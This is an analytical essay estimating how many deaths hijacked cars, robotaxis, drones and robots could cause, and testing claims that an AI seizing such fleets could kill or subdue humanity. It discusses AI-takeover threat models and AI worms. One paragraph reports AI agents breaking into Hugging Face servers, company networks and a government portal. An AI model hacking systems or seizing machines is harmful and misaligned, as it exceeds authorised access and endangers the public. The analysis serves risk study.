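# Whether hijacked civilian machines could cause more than local mass-casualty damage

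## The claim, the machines and the levels of harm

Hijacked civilian machines are cars, trucks, drones and robots that an intruder controls against their owners' wishes. Security researchers have shown they can take over single vehicles. A few writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have suggested that an AI that seized enough of these machines at once could kill or subdue humanity. The objection is that such machines keep to the roads, carry no weapons and soon stop working, so an attacker could cause disruption and terror but little more.

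Both positions are hard to test because the answer depends largely on which machines the intruder controls and what each can physically do. The word "catastrophe" is also ambiguous, since people have used it for anything from millions of deaths to human extinction.

### What an intruder could make each machine do

Most cars still have a human driver, and a hacker can control only what the car's electronics control, which is a good deal in recent models. In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, security researchers took over a Jeep Cherokee remotely. John Carlin, then head of the US Justice Department's national security division, described the result to an audience of car engineers in *Assistant Attorney General John P. Carlin Delivers Opening Remarks* (2016). He said the researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and "affect" the steering, which is a weaker claim than full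 control of the steering, and that they brought the car to a stop on a highway near downtown St. Louis. Making a car fail at speed can kill its occupants and whoever is in front of it. But the Jeep had no software for choosing a route or recognising a person, and it had a driver on board with good reason to resist. Cars with driver assistance, which can steer and brake under a human's supervision, come closer to what the claim requires.

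The Jeep case also shows why people worry about hijackings of more than one car. Its maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software. A flaw of that kind is a shared point of control, meaning a common defect, server or update channel through which an intruder could command many machines at once. A seized fleet is all the machines that one intruder commands at the same time. Without a shared point of control, a hijacker would have to take over cars one by one. The recall figure is the number of vehicles that needed the fix, and nobody has shown that an intruder could have driven them all at once.

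A robotaxi has no driver who could resist an intruder. Its software detects the street and plans a path through it, so an intruder who could command that software would have the ability to navigate, which the Jeep researchers lacked. An intruder who took over the company's control room would gain more at some companies than at others. Tesla's remote staff can drive the car themselves. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays reporting by the site Electrek, describes five collisions after a remote operator took over, with no reported speed above 9 mph. Waymo, Google's sister company, told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the car, which can accept or reject the advice. The one exception is a tool for moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, which Waymo says it has used only in training.

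In the mass failures recorded so far, robotaxis have stopped moving. In Wuhan, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 of them in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze, as the company had programmed them to do when a situation was unclear. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. Both incidents were accidents, but they suggest that an intruder would find it easier to immobilise a fleet than to use it to attack people, which would require overriding software designed to avoid hitting anyone.

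Consumer and delivery drones are not confined to roads, but they lack nearly everything that makes a car dangerous. They weigh little, they carry a camera or a parcel, and most stay in the air for well under an hour. An intruder could crash one or fly it somewhere it should not be. Footage of armed drones in war is a poor guide to what a hijacked delivery drone would do, because armed drones are built or modified to carry weapons.

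Researchers have misled the software of such machines without hijacking them. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes tests in which misleading text in the camera's view led a simulated drone to choose a crowded roof for an emergency landing and a driving system to choose a turn towards pedestrians. The method works on machines that pass near the text, so it doesn't give an attacker control of a fleet.

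Mobile robots are the most varied group. A wheeled delivery robot or a warehouse carrier can block a path or run into someone. A humanoid robot has arms and hands, so in principle it could harm a person in any way its strength, balance and battery allow, though current models need recharging after a few hours. Humanoid robots matter most to the claim about human extinction, but few exist so far.

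### The claim

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) presents a strong form of the claim, listing it among several dozen ways that AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. The imagined attacker is a fairly modest "narrow AI virus", malicious software that can trick users and adapt itself to different kinds of hardware but is well short of a general intelligence.

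Few computer systems could injure a person directly when the paper was written, but it predicted that automation and internet-connected devices would soon produce many more. It argues that a virus becomes a worldwide danger if the hardware it infects is present across the world or can act across it. The scale of the danger depends on the number of machines and the power of each. A virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons would need to infect only a few, while one in cars or household robots would need an enormous number. The paper predicts that the supply of dangerous hardware will grow, so that a later attack would be worse than an early one. It says that self-driving cars "could hunt people", that home robots could start to attack, and that an attack that reached "billions of sophisticated robots with a large degree of autonomy" might end in human extinction.

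Turchin and Denkenberger give thin support for the hunting cars. They rely on a projection that most new cars after 2030 will have some self-driving capability, which helps estimate how many machines there might be but not how many people each could kill or how long the hunt could go on. They estimate neither of these, and they leave the probability of each scenario to later work. Their passage about billions of autonomous robots is a conditional about a world that may come to exist, not a description of 2026.

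They also conclude that a virus affecting only one of their domains would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. In their view, that would take many viruses at about the same time, or a single virus that could get into almost every computer and was built to do maximum damage. They think small killer drones would be more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe on their own. If they are right, delivery drones are even less likely to cause one, because they carry parcels instead of explosives.

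So the extinction claim needs one intruder, or several acting together, to cross from one kind of machine to the next. It is unsettled whether AI makes that crossing easier. In an experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, small AI models copied themselves across cheap television boxes and smart ovens. For *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones*, Tom's Guide asked Giuseppe Serio, an executive at the vehicle-security firm Upstream, whether cars, drones and humanoid robots could be next. He thought the risk was becoming more realistic, because AI could take over adapting an attack to each new device. But he noted that the models in the experiment were slow and worked under simplified conditions, that nobody had yet demonstrated such a worm in the real world, and that these machines do not all run the same AI models. His caveats are more informative than his warning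 because Upstream sells protection against this threat.

Carlin himself had given a different warning two years before the paper. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 84 people by the first count and 86 by the final one. Eight days later Carlin told a car-industry conference in Detroit that with autonomous vehicles "the consequences are so much greater", but added that terrorists did not yet have the capability (Szczesny, *Connected, self-drive cars pose serious new security challenges*, 2016). He described a single car driving into a crowd, but he also considered a larger attack. Brown's *Driverless cars could be used for assassination, says Attorney General* quotes him on an attack affecting 100,000 cars, which he could imagine a state using as "a new form of warfare". By September he had announced a team of five to ten people to study connected devices, and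 he said the group did "not want to be alarmist", according to Reuters' *Why the Justice Department Is Taking a Closer Look at Connected Devices* (2016).

"Greater than Nice" covers a wide range of death tolls. An attack a hundred times as deadly would kill 8,600 people, and it would take about 116,000 attacks on the scale of Nice to kill ten million. Multiplying the 86 deaths at Nice by Carlin's 100,000 cars gives 8.6 million, which is close to ten million, but this assumes that every car would kill as many people as a heavy truck did on a promenade packed for a national holiday. The dispute about cars is almost entirely about how far below 86 the realistic number of deaths per car is.

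Carlin's caveat about capability has become outdated faster than the rest of his remarks. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (Associated Press, 2026) lists further intrusions in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta hacked companies and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. Every target on that timeline is a website, a server or a company network, and no public account mentions a vehicle, drone or robot fleet. However, the companies have described only a small part of the tens of thousands of incidents reported in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), which takes its figure from the news site Axios.

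### The objection

The reply to this is that the machines are road-bound, unarmed and short-lived. People tend to treat these three points as one, but they do not apply equally to every machine.

Cars and trucks are road-bound. They cannot climb stairs or follow anyone through a door, so most of them cannot reach a person who gets indoors. Drones do not have these limits, and walking robots have them only in part.

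Being unarmed greatly limits the harm that drones and small robots can do, because they have little mass or strength. It limits a truck much less. The truck in the Nice attack killed people through its mass and speed, and a hijacked vehicle would kill in the same way.

Attacks by any of these machines would be short. Cars run out of fuel or charge and wreck themselves on what they hit, drones come down within the hour, and nobody is going to refuel a machine that has just attacked people. Meanwhile, owners, police and network operators would be trying to shut the fleet down. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems in time to avoid a global catastrophe, but they argue that a sudden breakthrough or a synchronised surprise attack could still "spell doom". Surprise does help an attacker through the first hours, but the machines still run out of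 fuel or charge, and an attack that has to reach billions of people needs much more than hours.

The objection is about the machines as weapons, but most of them also transport food, medicine and workers. Turchin and Denkenberger include transport among the industries whose failure could bring famine, and a truck can contribute to that harm by standing still with its engine off. The objection's points that the machines are road-bound and unarmed do not address this harm, though its point that they are short-lived may.

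### The levels of harm

Five levels of harm are enough to keep the argument honest.

| Level | Meaning | An event of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Local mass-casualty event | An attack kills tens to thousands of people while the society around it keeps working and can respond | The Nice truck attack, 86 deaths |
| National disaster | Tens of thousands to about a million deaths | The Sichuan earthquake of 2008, nearly 90,000 dead or missing |
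| Global catastrophe | Ten million deaths or more, across many countries | The influenza pandemic of 1918 |
| Disempowerment | Humanity's lasting loss of the ability to direct events, whatever the number of deaths | None |
| Extinction | No survivors | None |

The figure of ten million comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays that helped define the field. They loosely defined a global catastrophic risk as one of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and gave two examples to show the scale they meant. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would, even if some region of the world was unharmed. They deliberately left the definition vague between those points because they saw no need for a precise cut-off. Baum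 (2009), reviewing the book, nevertheless read the larger figures as a rough threshold, which is the best way to use them. The gap in the table between one million and ten million deaths falls within the same grey area, so it matters little whether an attack that killed four million people is given the higher label.

The table differs from the book in two ways. It counts deaths but not dollars, which is a real limitation because the economy depends on these machines for transport. It also requires a global catastrophe to affect many countries, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, which took place in a single country.

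Disempowerment is hard to rank by death toll, because a population could lose control of its future with almost nobody killed. Bostrom and Cirkovic use a separate concept, existential risk, which covers both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and a permanent and drastic reduction in its quality of life compared with what would otherwise have been possible. Most forms of lasting rule by a hostile AI would qualify. Turchin and Denkenberger use "global catastrophe" to mean extinction or the end of civilisation, a much higher threshold than ten million deaths. Someone who takes the term from one work and the evidence from the other will claim far more than either supports.

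### Killing many, killing everyone and gaining control

The claim that hijacked machines could "kill or subdue humanity" combines three assertions, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

The death toll from hijacked machines is found by multiplication, so anyone who claims that they could kill many people has to say how many machines the intruder controls, how many people each one kills before it stops, and how long the attack can continue. All three can be estimated from crashes, past attacks and fleet sizes.

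Killing everyone is a different problem from killing many people, and a larger death toll is only weak evidence that an attacker could do it. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of events with more than ten million deaths includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars, and most people in the world survived each of them. To cause extinction, an attacker has to reach people on islands, at sea and in valleys without a road, and has to keep doing so while the survivors hide and adapt. Cars are concentrated elsewhere. The extinction claim therefore depends on whether the attacker has any means of reaching the last few million people, and the number of deaths in the first week has little bearing on it.

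Gaining control may not require any deaths. It requires that people obey, or that machines can do the work people do now, for years, with someone or something maintaining the machines throughout. If a fleet killed a million people and then stopped working, a very large number of angry survivors would still be in charge. An AI might also gain lasting power while hardly using vehicles, as in some written scenarios known as takeover stories. Evidence about control therefore has to come from policing, occupation and the replacement of labour, and we can learn almost nothing about those from how deadly a car is in a crowd.

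### The United States as a worked case

The United States is a useful example because it has many vehicles and counts them carefully, and numbers for one country are easier to check than numbers for the world. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) puts the national total at 298 million registered vehicles in 2024, the highest ever. With about 340 million inhabitants, the country has about seven vehicles for every eight people. The agency's detailed table lists 271 million of them as light-duty vehicles (cars, vans, pickups and the like) and 16 million as heavier trucks. The rest are motorcycles and buses.

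Ten million deaths in the United States alone would be about 3 per cent of its population. A worldwide attack could kill fewer Americans and still count as a global catastrophe. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if they died in proportion, they would account for some 400,000 of ten million deaths. Their share would probably be higher, since few countries have so many cars per head, but 400,000 is a useful lower benchmark for estimates of American deaths.

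The figure of 298 million is an upper limit, and a poor estimate of how many vehicles an attacker could seize. Many of those vehicles are too old to have a data connection. The connected ones come from competing manufacturers with their own software and servers, so even a very bad flaw might expose only a million or two. It is harder to say how many cars have driver assistance good enough to steer without a human. Those cars matter more to the claim than robotaxis do, because private owners have bought far more of them than there are robotaxis in any company's fleet.

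Robotaxis are still rare. Waymo has more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to GSMinfo, or about one for every 75,000 registered vehicles. Gil (2026) reports in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that Uber and its partners Lucid and Nuro began tests without safety drivers in November 2026, and that under their original agreement they planned for at least 20,000 cars over six years. Even if those 20,000 cars were on American roads today, the two fleets together would make up fewer than one in 10,000 registered vehicles.

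## Estimating deaths from seized cars

The number of people that hijacked cars could kill depends first on how many cars one intruder could control at once. The number of "connected" cars is as poor a guide to this as the number of registered cars, though people on both sides of the argument often cite it.

A connected car has its own link to the mobile network. A remotely reachable car is a connected car in which an intruder could use that link to send commands to the engine, the brakes or other driving systems. A remotely steerable car is a remotely reachable car in which those commands could also control the steering. Each category is smaller than the one before, and the evidence about its size is weaker.

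Connected cars are the easiest to count. *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the Los Angeles advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, put them at about 50 million in the United States, or 20 per cent of the cars in use. General Motors was already selling only connected cars, Toyota and Ford planned to do the same by 2020, and the group expected two thirds of new cars to have an online connection to their safety-critical systems by 2022. Two thirds of the 17 million cars that Americans were then buying each year is about 11 million, so well over 100 million connected cars today seems a reasonable guess.

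Consumer Watchdog treats nearly all connected cars as reachable, because it thinks most designs leave some path from the internet to the driving systems. Its evidence is more than a dozen demonstrations over a decade, including the Jeep hack. But each demonstration shows only that one model was reachable until its maker fixed the flaw. In SecurityWeek's *Connected Cars Could be a Threat to National Security, Group Claims*, Dmitry Kurbatov of the security firm Positive Technologies called the known cases "well organized lab tests rather than real life incidents". The number of reachable cars on a given day is the number with a flaw that some intruder has found and the maker hasn't yet fixed, which could be anywhere from none to millions.

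A reliable count of cars that an attacker could steer is even harder to find. Consumer Watchdog mentions steering only briefly, saying that an attack could also affect it in cars that control it electronically. Its casualty estimate mostly covers cars that fail and crash.

### Limits on simultaneous control

An intruder who wants to seize many cars at once needs a point of control that the cars share. Cars from different makers rarely share one, because a flaw in one company's software or electronics usually won't affect another's cars. Even Consumer Watchdog, which was trying to alarm its readers, concluded that an attack would probably stay within one make. General Motors, the largest American seller at the time, had 17 per cent of the market, and Toyota and Ford each had a little over 14 per cent.

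*Kill Switch* also says that most connected vehicles "share the same vulnerability", which seems to contradict this. Both statements can be true, because the makers may all have made the same kind of design mistake, but an intruder would have to work out each maker's version separately.

An intruder might get past the one-make limit in two ways. Carmakers buy software from outside suppliers, and Consumer Watchdog names Tesla, Audi, Hyundai and Mercedes among those that rely on it heavily. A flaw in a component that several makers use could give an intruder a way into more than one make, although the machinery behind it would differ in each car. The intruder could also collect a separate flaw for each maker. SecurityWeek mentions a group of seven researchers who found weaknesses in vehicles from 16 carmakers, so there are plenty to collect. Keeping that many flaws working and undiscovered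 until the same day would take a human team a lot of work. It might take a large number of AI agents much less, although nobody has yet shown an AI doing this with cars. This possibility seems to be the best reason to doubt that the one-make limit will last.

A flaw can also be widespread but give an intruder little control. In 2016, researchers at the University of Birmingham found weaknesses in the keyless entry systems of more than 100 million Volkswagen cars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue hackers and hostile states could 'kill millions' using hijacked cars* (2017). Those weaknesses let a thief unlock a car, but they did not let anyone drive all 100 million. The Jeep recall covered only 1.4 million vehicles, but it is a better guide to the size of a seized fleet because it concerned the engine and brakes.

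### Fleets with a single owner

Robotaxi fleets lack the variety that protects private cars, because one company owns the vehicles and runs much the same software in all of them. In June 2026 Waymo decided to recall its robotaxis because some had driven into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 3,871 vehicles, a good indication of how large such a fleet is. Waymo owned all of them and updated their software between 16 and 29 June.

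The June recall covered only cars that can drive on freeways without a human, so the whole fleet may have been larger. Two more recalls in November each covered 4,488 vehicles, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes to be every car Waymo runs.

These recalls show that Waymo could remotely change the behaviour of thousands of cars in two weeks. An intruder with the company's access could presumably do the same. Cars running identical software also make the same mistakes. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

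Yet someone with access to a fleet's software may not be able to make the cars do what they want. NHTSA is investigating whether an update that Waymo sent out in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's engineers wrote this software and were trying to change its behavior only slightly, whereas an intruder who wanted the cars to attack people would have to make it do the opposite of what it was designed to do.

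A central fault also does not always reach the whole fleet. When robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, police counted "at least 100" stopped cars. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that the service had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. Because the police count is a minimum, the share that stopped may have been well above a tenth. Police reported no injuries, and passengers could get out, though heavy traffic made some reluctant to try, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

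Robotaxi fleets are currently too small to cause a global catastrophe. If an intruder took control of all 4,488 Waymo cars and each killed one person, about 4,500 people would die. To kill ten million, each car would have to kill more than 2,200. A larger death toll would require hijacking private cars, which are far more numerous but mostly much less capable.

### The *Kill Switch* estimate

Consumer Watchdog's report contains a rare published attempt to estimate how many people a mass hijacking of private cars would kill. The group wrote it with unnamed car-industry engineers while campaigning for a cheap switch that would let owners disconnect their cars from the internet. One purpose of the switch was to let traffic resume after an attack without the months of checks the group otherwise expected. A spokeswoman for the carmakers' trade association suggested, perhaps rightly, that the group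 was seeking publicity ahead of a hacking conference. None of the critics SecurityWeek quoted challenged the casualty figures, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check.

The calculation starts with a number of vulnerable cars and multiplies it by four terms.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable cars that the intruder actually infects | 80% | Assumption |
| Moving share, the fraction of cars on the road at the daily peak | 7%, or 19 million of about 270 million | 2009 national travel survey |
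| Infected moving cars that have a collision | 80% | Assumption |
| Deaths per collision | 1 in 200 | NHTSA data for 2016 |

The product, 0.80 × 0.07 × 0.80 × 1/200, is about 0.00022 deaths per vulnerable car, or one death for every 4,464 cars. Consumer Watchdog rounds this to one in 4,500.

Suppose that three million cars are vulnerable, roughly what a top carmaker sells in the United States in a year, and that the intruder infects 2.4 million of them. About 168,000 of those are on the road at peak traffic. About 134,000 crash, and at one death per 200 crashes, 672 people die.

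Consumer Watchdog's headline figure is 3,000 deaths, about the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The group uses the same three million cars but raises the death rate from one in 4,500 to one in 1,000. It argues that an attacker could deliberately make the crashes worse, protective equipment might not work, and ambulances and hospitals could have more injured people than they could treat. These are sensible reasons to expect more deaths, but they don't show how many more. The group says only that it is "reasonable to assume" that the rate could rise that high.

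Most of the headline estimate is therefore judgement. If the first three terms stay as they were, the rate of one in 1,000 means that each collision kills one person in 45 instead of one in 200, which is about four and a half times as deadly as an ordinary collision. That is not absurd, because ordinary collisions include many bumps in car parks and slow queues, and a car that can't brake is likely to hit things harder. But when the most cars are on the road, many of them are barely moving, which would make crashes less deadly.

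### The measured and the guessed terms

The moving share and the deaths per collision were measured, but the data are old. Travel habits have changed since 2009, and cars have become somewhat safer for their occupants. An error of a few tenths in either term would not change the level of harm.

The two 80 per cent figures are generous guesses. The report's only explanation for the infection rate is that some vehicles may escape, and it offers no trial or past incident to support the collision rate. Drivers would still be in these cars, and many would manage to slow down, steer clear or stop. Raising both figures to the maximum of 100 per cent would increase the number of deaths by a little over half. Lower values could change the estimate much more. If the intruder infected a tenth of the vulnerable cars and half of the moving ones crashed, the rate would fall to about one death per 57,000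 cars.

The calculation also overestimates deaths when the seized fleet is large. It multiplies the number of crashing cars by the rate of deaths per crash, which assumes that each hijacked car is in a separate crash. This causes little error for a small fleet, because hijacked cars would mostly hit vehicles outside the fleet. But if an intruder hijacked nearly every car on the road, the hijacked cars would mostly hit one another. Each crash would then involve two of them, so deaths would be around half of what the formula gives.

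Even the rate of one in 4,500 assumes an enormous increase in danger. NHTSA puts the American death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, so if nine million cars each drove ten miles, about one person would die. In Consumer Watchdog's calculation, one person dies for every 250 infected cars on the road. Although the estimate leaves out deliberate steering at first, it is not conservative, because it already assumes that most of the hijacked cars in motion crash within a short time, which has never happened.

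### From one make to every car

Consumer Watchdog considers only one or a few model years of a single make, and says that several years' worth of cars could cause several times as many deaths as the 11 September attacks. The claim about humanity requires far larger numbers, so the estimates below apply both rates to larger fleets. They use a round figure of 1.5 billion vehicles for the world total and assume that a fifth of the cars escape infection.

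| Vulnerable vehicles | Deaths at 1 in 4,500 | Deaths at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million, the Jeep recall | 300 | 1,400 |
| 3 million, one large maker's yearly sales | 670 | 3,000 |
| 50 million, all connected American cars in 2019 | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| 270 million, the whole American fleet | 60,000 | 270,000 |
| 1.5 billion, the whole world's fleet | 330,000 | 1.5 million |

The line for 50 million cars is also an upper limit for an attack on a single make. A company with just under a fifth of the market would have about that many cars on the road. An attack on all of them would be a national disaster, and a terrible one at the higher rate, but it would require every car to be connected and to share a flaw found in about twenty years of models.

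The two bottom lines assume that the intruder can do everything except make each car deadlier. They are not forecasts, because tens of millions of American cars have no data link and no known flaw affects every make. Even under that assumption, the death toll from the whole world's fleet is well below ten million. It is 1.5 million at the rate that Consumer Watchdog reached by judgement, and a third of a million at the rate it calculated.

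NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or about a hundred a day, down from 39,254 in 2024. The fall has continued, with an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026). At the 2025 rate, the 3,000 deaths in *Kill Switch* equal about a month of American road deaths, the 60,000 for the whole American fleet about twenty months, and the 270,000 a little over seven years. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 1.2 million people die on the roads worldwide each year, so ten million deaths would equal more than eight years of road deaths worldwide.

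The comparison can mislead by making a mass hijacking sound tolerable. A country copes with a hundred deaths a day partly because they are spread across places and hours, and an ambulance can usually get through. In the whole-fleet case, about 12 million American cars would crash at nearly the same time, compared with about seven million crashes in all of last year, as estimated from that year's deaths at one death per 200 crashes. No emergency service could deal with so many crashes at once, and some people would die of injuries they would normally survive. This is the best argument for a rate above one in 4,500, and it gets stronger as the seized fleet gets larger.

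### What ten million deaths would require

To cause ten million deaths in the United States alone, the 19 million cars on the road at the peak would have to kill one person for every two cars. Consumer Watchdog's higher estimate, a rate of one in 1,000, comes to one death for every 56 infected cars in motion. The cars would therefore have to be about thirty times as deadly as that estimate implies, and about 130 times as deadly as Consumer Watchdog's calculated rate implies.

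Ten million deaths would be easier to reach if the attack were worldwide. If 7 per cent of the world's vehicles are moving at once, which is only an extrapolation from the American survey, then 105 million are moving, and the attack would have to cause about one death for every ten of them. Because a fifth of the vehicles escape infection, the rate needed among the rest is between six and seven times the higher rate. Bolder assumptions about steering could close that gap, but the intruder would still need nearly every vehicle on earth, including hundreds of millions that have no connection of any kind.

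The American share of such a catastrophe would be larger than the 400,000 deaths implied by population alone. The United States has about 18 per cent of the world's vehicles, so if deaths were proportional to vehicles, its share of ten million deaths would be about 1.8 million. The whole-fleet figure of 270,000 is about two-thirds of the 400,000 benchmark but only about 15 per cent of 1.8 million.

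### The claim that millions could die

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, made the boldest claim of any specialist about deaths from hacked cars. In November 2017 he told *The Times* that a country capable of a cyberattack could "kill millions of civilians" by hacking cars. According to IBTimes UK, which reported the interview, he also claimed that hackers could remotely access any car built since 2005 and then tamper with its brakes, power steering and locks.

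Rob Wainwright, then director of the European police agency Europol, replied on Twitter that "sensationalist comments like this" would not get people to take the subject seriously. A spokesperson for the British motor industry said that new cars had never been more secure. Neither response contains a number, and the article includes no calculation by Cappos, so readers can't judge his claim from the exchange.

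The figures above can test Cappos's claim more fairly. "Millions" of deaths has to mean at least two million. He was talking about a war between countries, so the deaths would presumably fall in one of them, and the United States has so many cars that it suits his claim better than almost any other country. If an enemy state could infect 80 per cent of the entire American fleet, the rate of one in 1,000 gives 270,000 deaths. Two million is more than seven times that. If the state could reach only the 50 million cars that were connected two years after he spoke, the same rate gives 50,000 deaths, and two million is forty times that.

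The claim is even less plausible for Britain, where the interview appeared. According to IBTimes UK, the country had about nine million cars with a wireless internet connection. At one death per 1,000 cars, an attack on all of them would kill 9,000 people. If 7 per cent of them were on the road, those cars, about 630,000 in all, would have to kill an average of more than three people each for deaths to reach two million.

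The estimate depends heavily on his statement about cars built since 2005, which implies that nearly the whole fleet is vulnerable. That is hard to reconcile with Consumer Watchdog's count, in which only a fifth of American cars had a connection in 2019. He may have been including attacks from close by, since many older cars have short-range wireless equipment. That would make the statement more accurate, but an attacker who has to be near each car can't seize millions of them on one day.

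Even the lower estimates run to hundreds or thousands of deaths from a single flaw, so Cappos was right that carmakers had a national security problem. But he overstated its size by a factor of seven on assumptions that heavily favour his claim, and by much more on realistic ones. His claim could still come true if seized cars became far deadlier than these estimates assume, most obviously if attackers could control the steering.

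### What deliberate steering could change

A car is much more dangerous when an attacker can steer it at people than when it loses its brakes and hits whatever is in front of it, as vehicle-ramming attacks show. The truck in Nice killed 86 people. In November 2024, a man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, in southern China, and killed 35. On the first day of 2025, an attacker in a pickup truck killed 14 people in New Orleans.

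In Consumer Watchdog's higher estimate, it takes about 780 infected cars in motion to kill 14 people, the number one man killed in New Orleans with a single vehicle. A small number of well-steered cars could therefore kill more people than all the others combined. If one in a thousand of the 19 million American cars on the road killed as many people as he did, those 19,000 cars would kill 266,000, almost exactly the estimate for the entire fleet at one in 1,000. This is a reason to doubt that the *Kill Switch* figures are an upper limit, because a fairly small change in what some cars can do would double the result.

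The real increase would probably be much smaller. These three attacks are among the worst on record, and many rammings injure a few people and kill nobody. Each of the three also had a driver who could see where he was going and change course. Few cars on the road today could do that without a driver, and the driver of a hijacked private car would be trying to stop the attack.

Multiplying the death toll of a single attack, such as 14 or 86, by the number of hijacked cars doesn't work well either, because the ten-thousandth car would find far fewer people to hit than the first. A ramming attack kills many people when they are close together, in the open and unaware of the danger. Only so many such gatherings exist at a given moment, and the first few attacks would empty the rest. People who have heard that cars are running others down go indoors, and wrecked cars soon get in the way of those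 still moving.

Nobody has measured how quickly the deaths per car would fall, so the size of the steering effect is a matter of judgement. If it multiplied the deaths in the higher estimate by five, which seems generous for a fleet in which most cars can't choose their own route, an attack on all 50 million cars of one make would kill 250,000 people. An attack on three million cars would kill 15,000. Either would be a national disaster or close to one, but the death toll would be far below ten million.

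This conclusion applies to the cars of 2026 and could change greatly as cars become able to drive themselves. The estimates are low largely because 93 per cent of cars are parked even at the busiest time, and an empty parked car ordinarily can't move unless it is driverless. If every car in the United States could drive itself, the moving share could in principle rise from 7 per cent towards 100 per cent. That would multiply the whole-fleet estimates by about 14, to 860,000 deaths at the calculated rate and nearly 3.9 million at the higher one. Cappos's "millions" would then be possible, and Turchin and Denkenberger, who were writing about a future full of autonomous machines, would have a stronger case about cars than they have now.

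Multiplying by 14 is too simple, though. American roads could not hold 270 million moving vehicles, and most would be stuck behind one another within minutes. Most people who die in crashes are in or on a vehicle, so a crash between two empty cars would usually kill nobody, and the ordinary rate of deaths per collision would no longer apply. The intruder would still need a way to break into every make of vehicle at once.

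## Estimating deaths from seized drones and robots

The danger from a small drone depends mainly on what it carries, whereas a car can kill people by its weight and speed alone. Most of the deaths that people associate with drones come from the explosives that military drones carry, but an intruder who seizes a delivery drone gets only the drone and its parcel.

Much of the disagreement about drones comes from not distinguishing the drone from the weapon it carries. Almost all the evidence that small drones could kill on a huge scale concerns purpose-built armed drones. Robots raise a different problem, because some are strong enough to kill without a weapon, but very few of those can move from place to place.

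### What a collision with a drone can do

The energy a moving object can deliver on impact is half its mass times the square of its speed. The table uses rounded figures from manufacturers' specifications and includes a family car for comparison.

| Machine | Mass | Speed | Flight time | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger folding camera drone | 1 kg | 75 km/h | 30 to 45 minutes | 220 joules |
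| Light delivery drone, such as Wing's | 5.5 kg | 105 km/h | Under half an hour | 2,300 joules |
| Heavy delivery drone, such as Amazon's | 37 kg | 110 km/h | Under half an hour | 17,000 joules |
| Family car in town | 1,500 kg | 50 km/h | Not applicable | 145,000 joules |

The car has more than 600 times the energy of the camera drone. Amazon's drone has about an eighth of the car's energy, which is enough to kill someone, but such machines are still rare. Camera drones are common, and many weigh only a quarter of a kilogram.

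Deaths of bystanders hit by unarmed consumer drones appear to be extremely rare, so an estimate has to start from injuries and crash tests. Khan and Brown (2021), in *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children*, searched ten years of records from a sample of American emergency departments and found 26 injured children. Most were hurt on the head or face, and cuts were the most common diagnosis. The national number would be higher because the sample covers only some hospitals, but 26 is still a small number for a product that people fly in parks and gardens.

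Crash tests are less reassuring. In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Campolettano, Bland and colleagues (2017) flew three commercial drones, weighing between 1.2 and 11 kg, into a crash-test dummy and also dropped them on it. The estimated risk of a serious or worse injury (grade 3 or above on a standard medical scale) never exceeded 11.6 per cent in live flight, but it was above 50 per cent in several of the drops. A falling drone is therefore more dangerous than one that flies into somebody, and *Experimental Investigation and Safety Classification Evaluation of Small Drone Collision with Humans* also identifies vertical crashes as a particular danger to the head and neck. Campolettano and colleagues concluded that the larger models were unsafe to fly over people and that some smaller drones probably were safe.

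These results allow a rough estimate of the deaths from a seized fleet of drones. The estimate depends on the number of drones, the share that hit a person, the risk of serious injury from a hit, and the share of serious injuries that are fatal. The fatal share is a guess, but one in ten seems reasonable.

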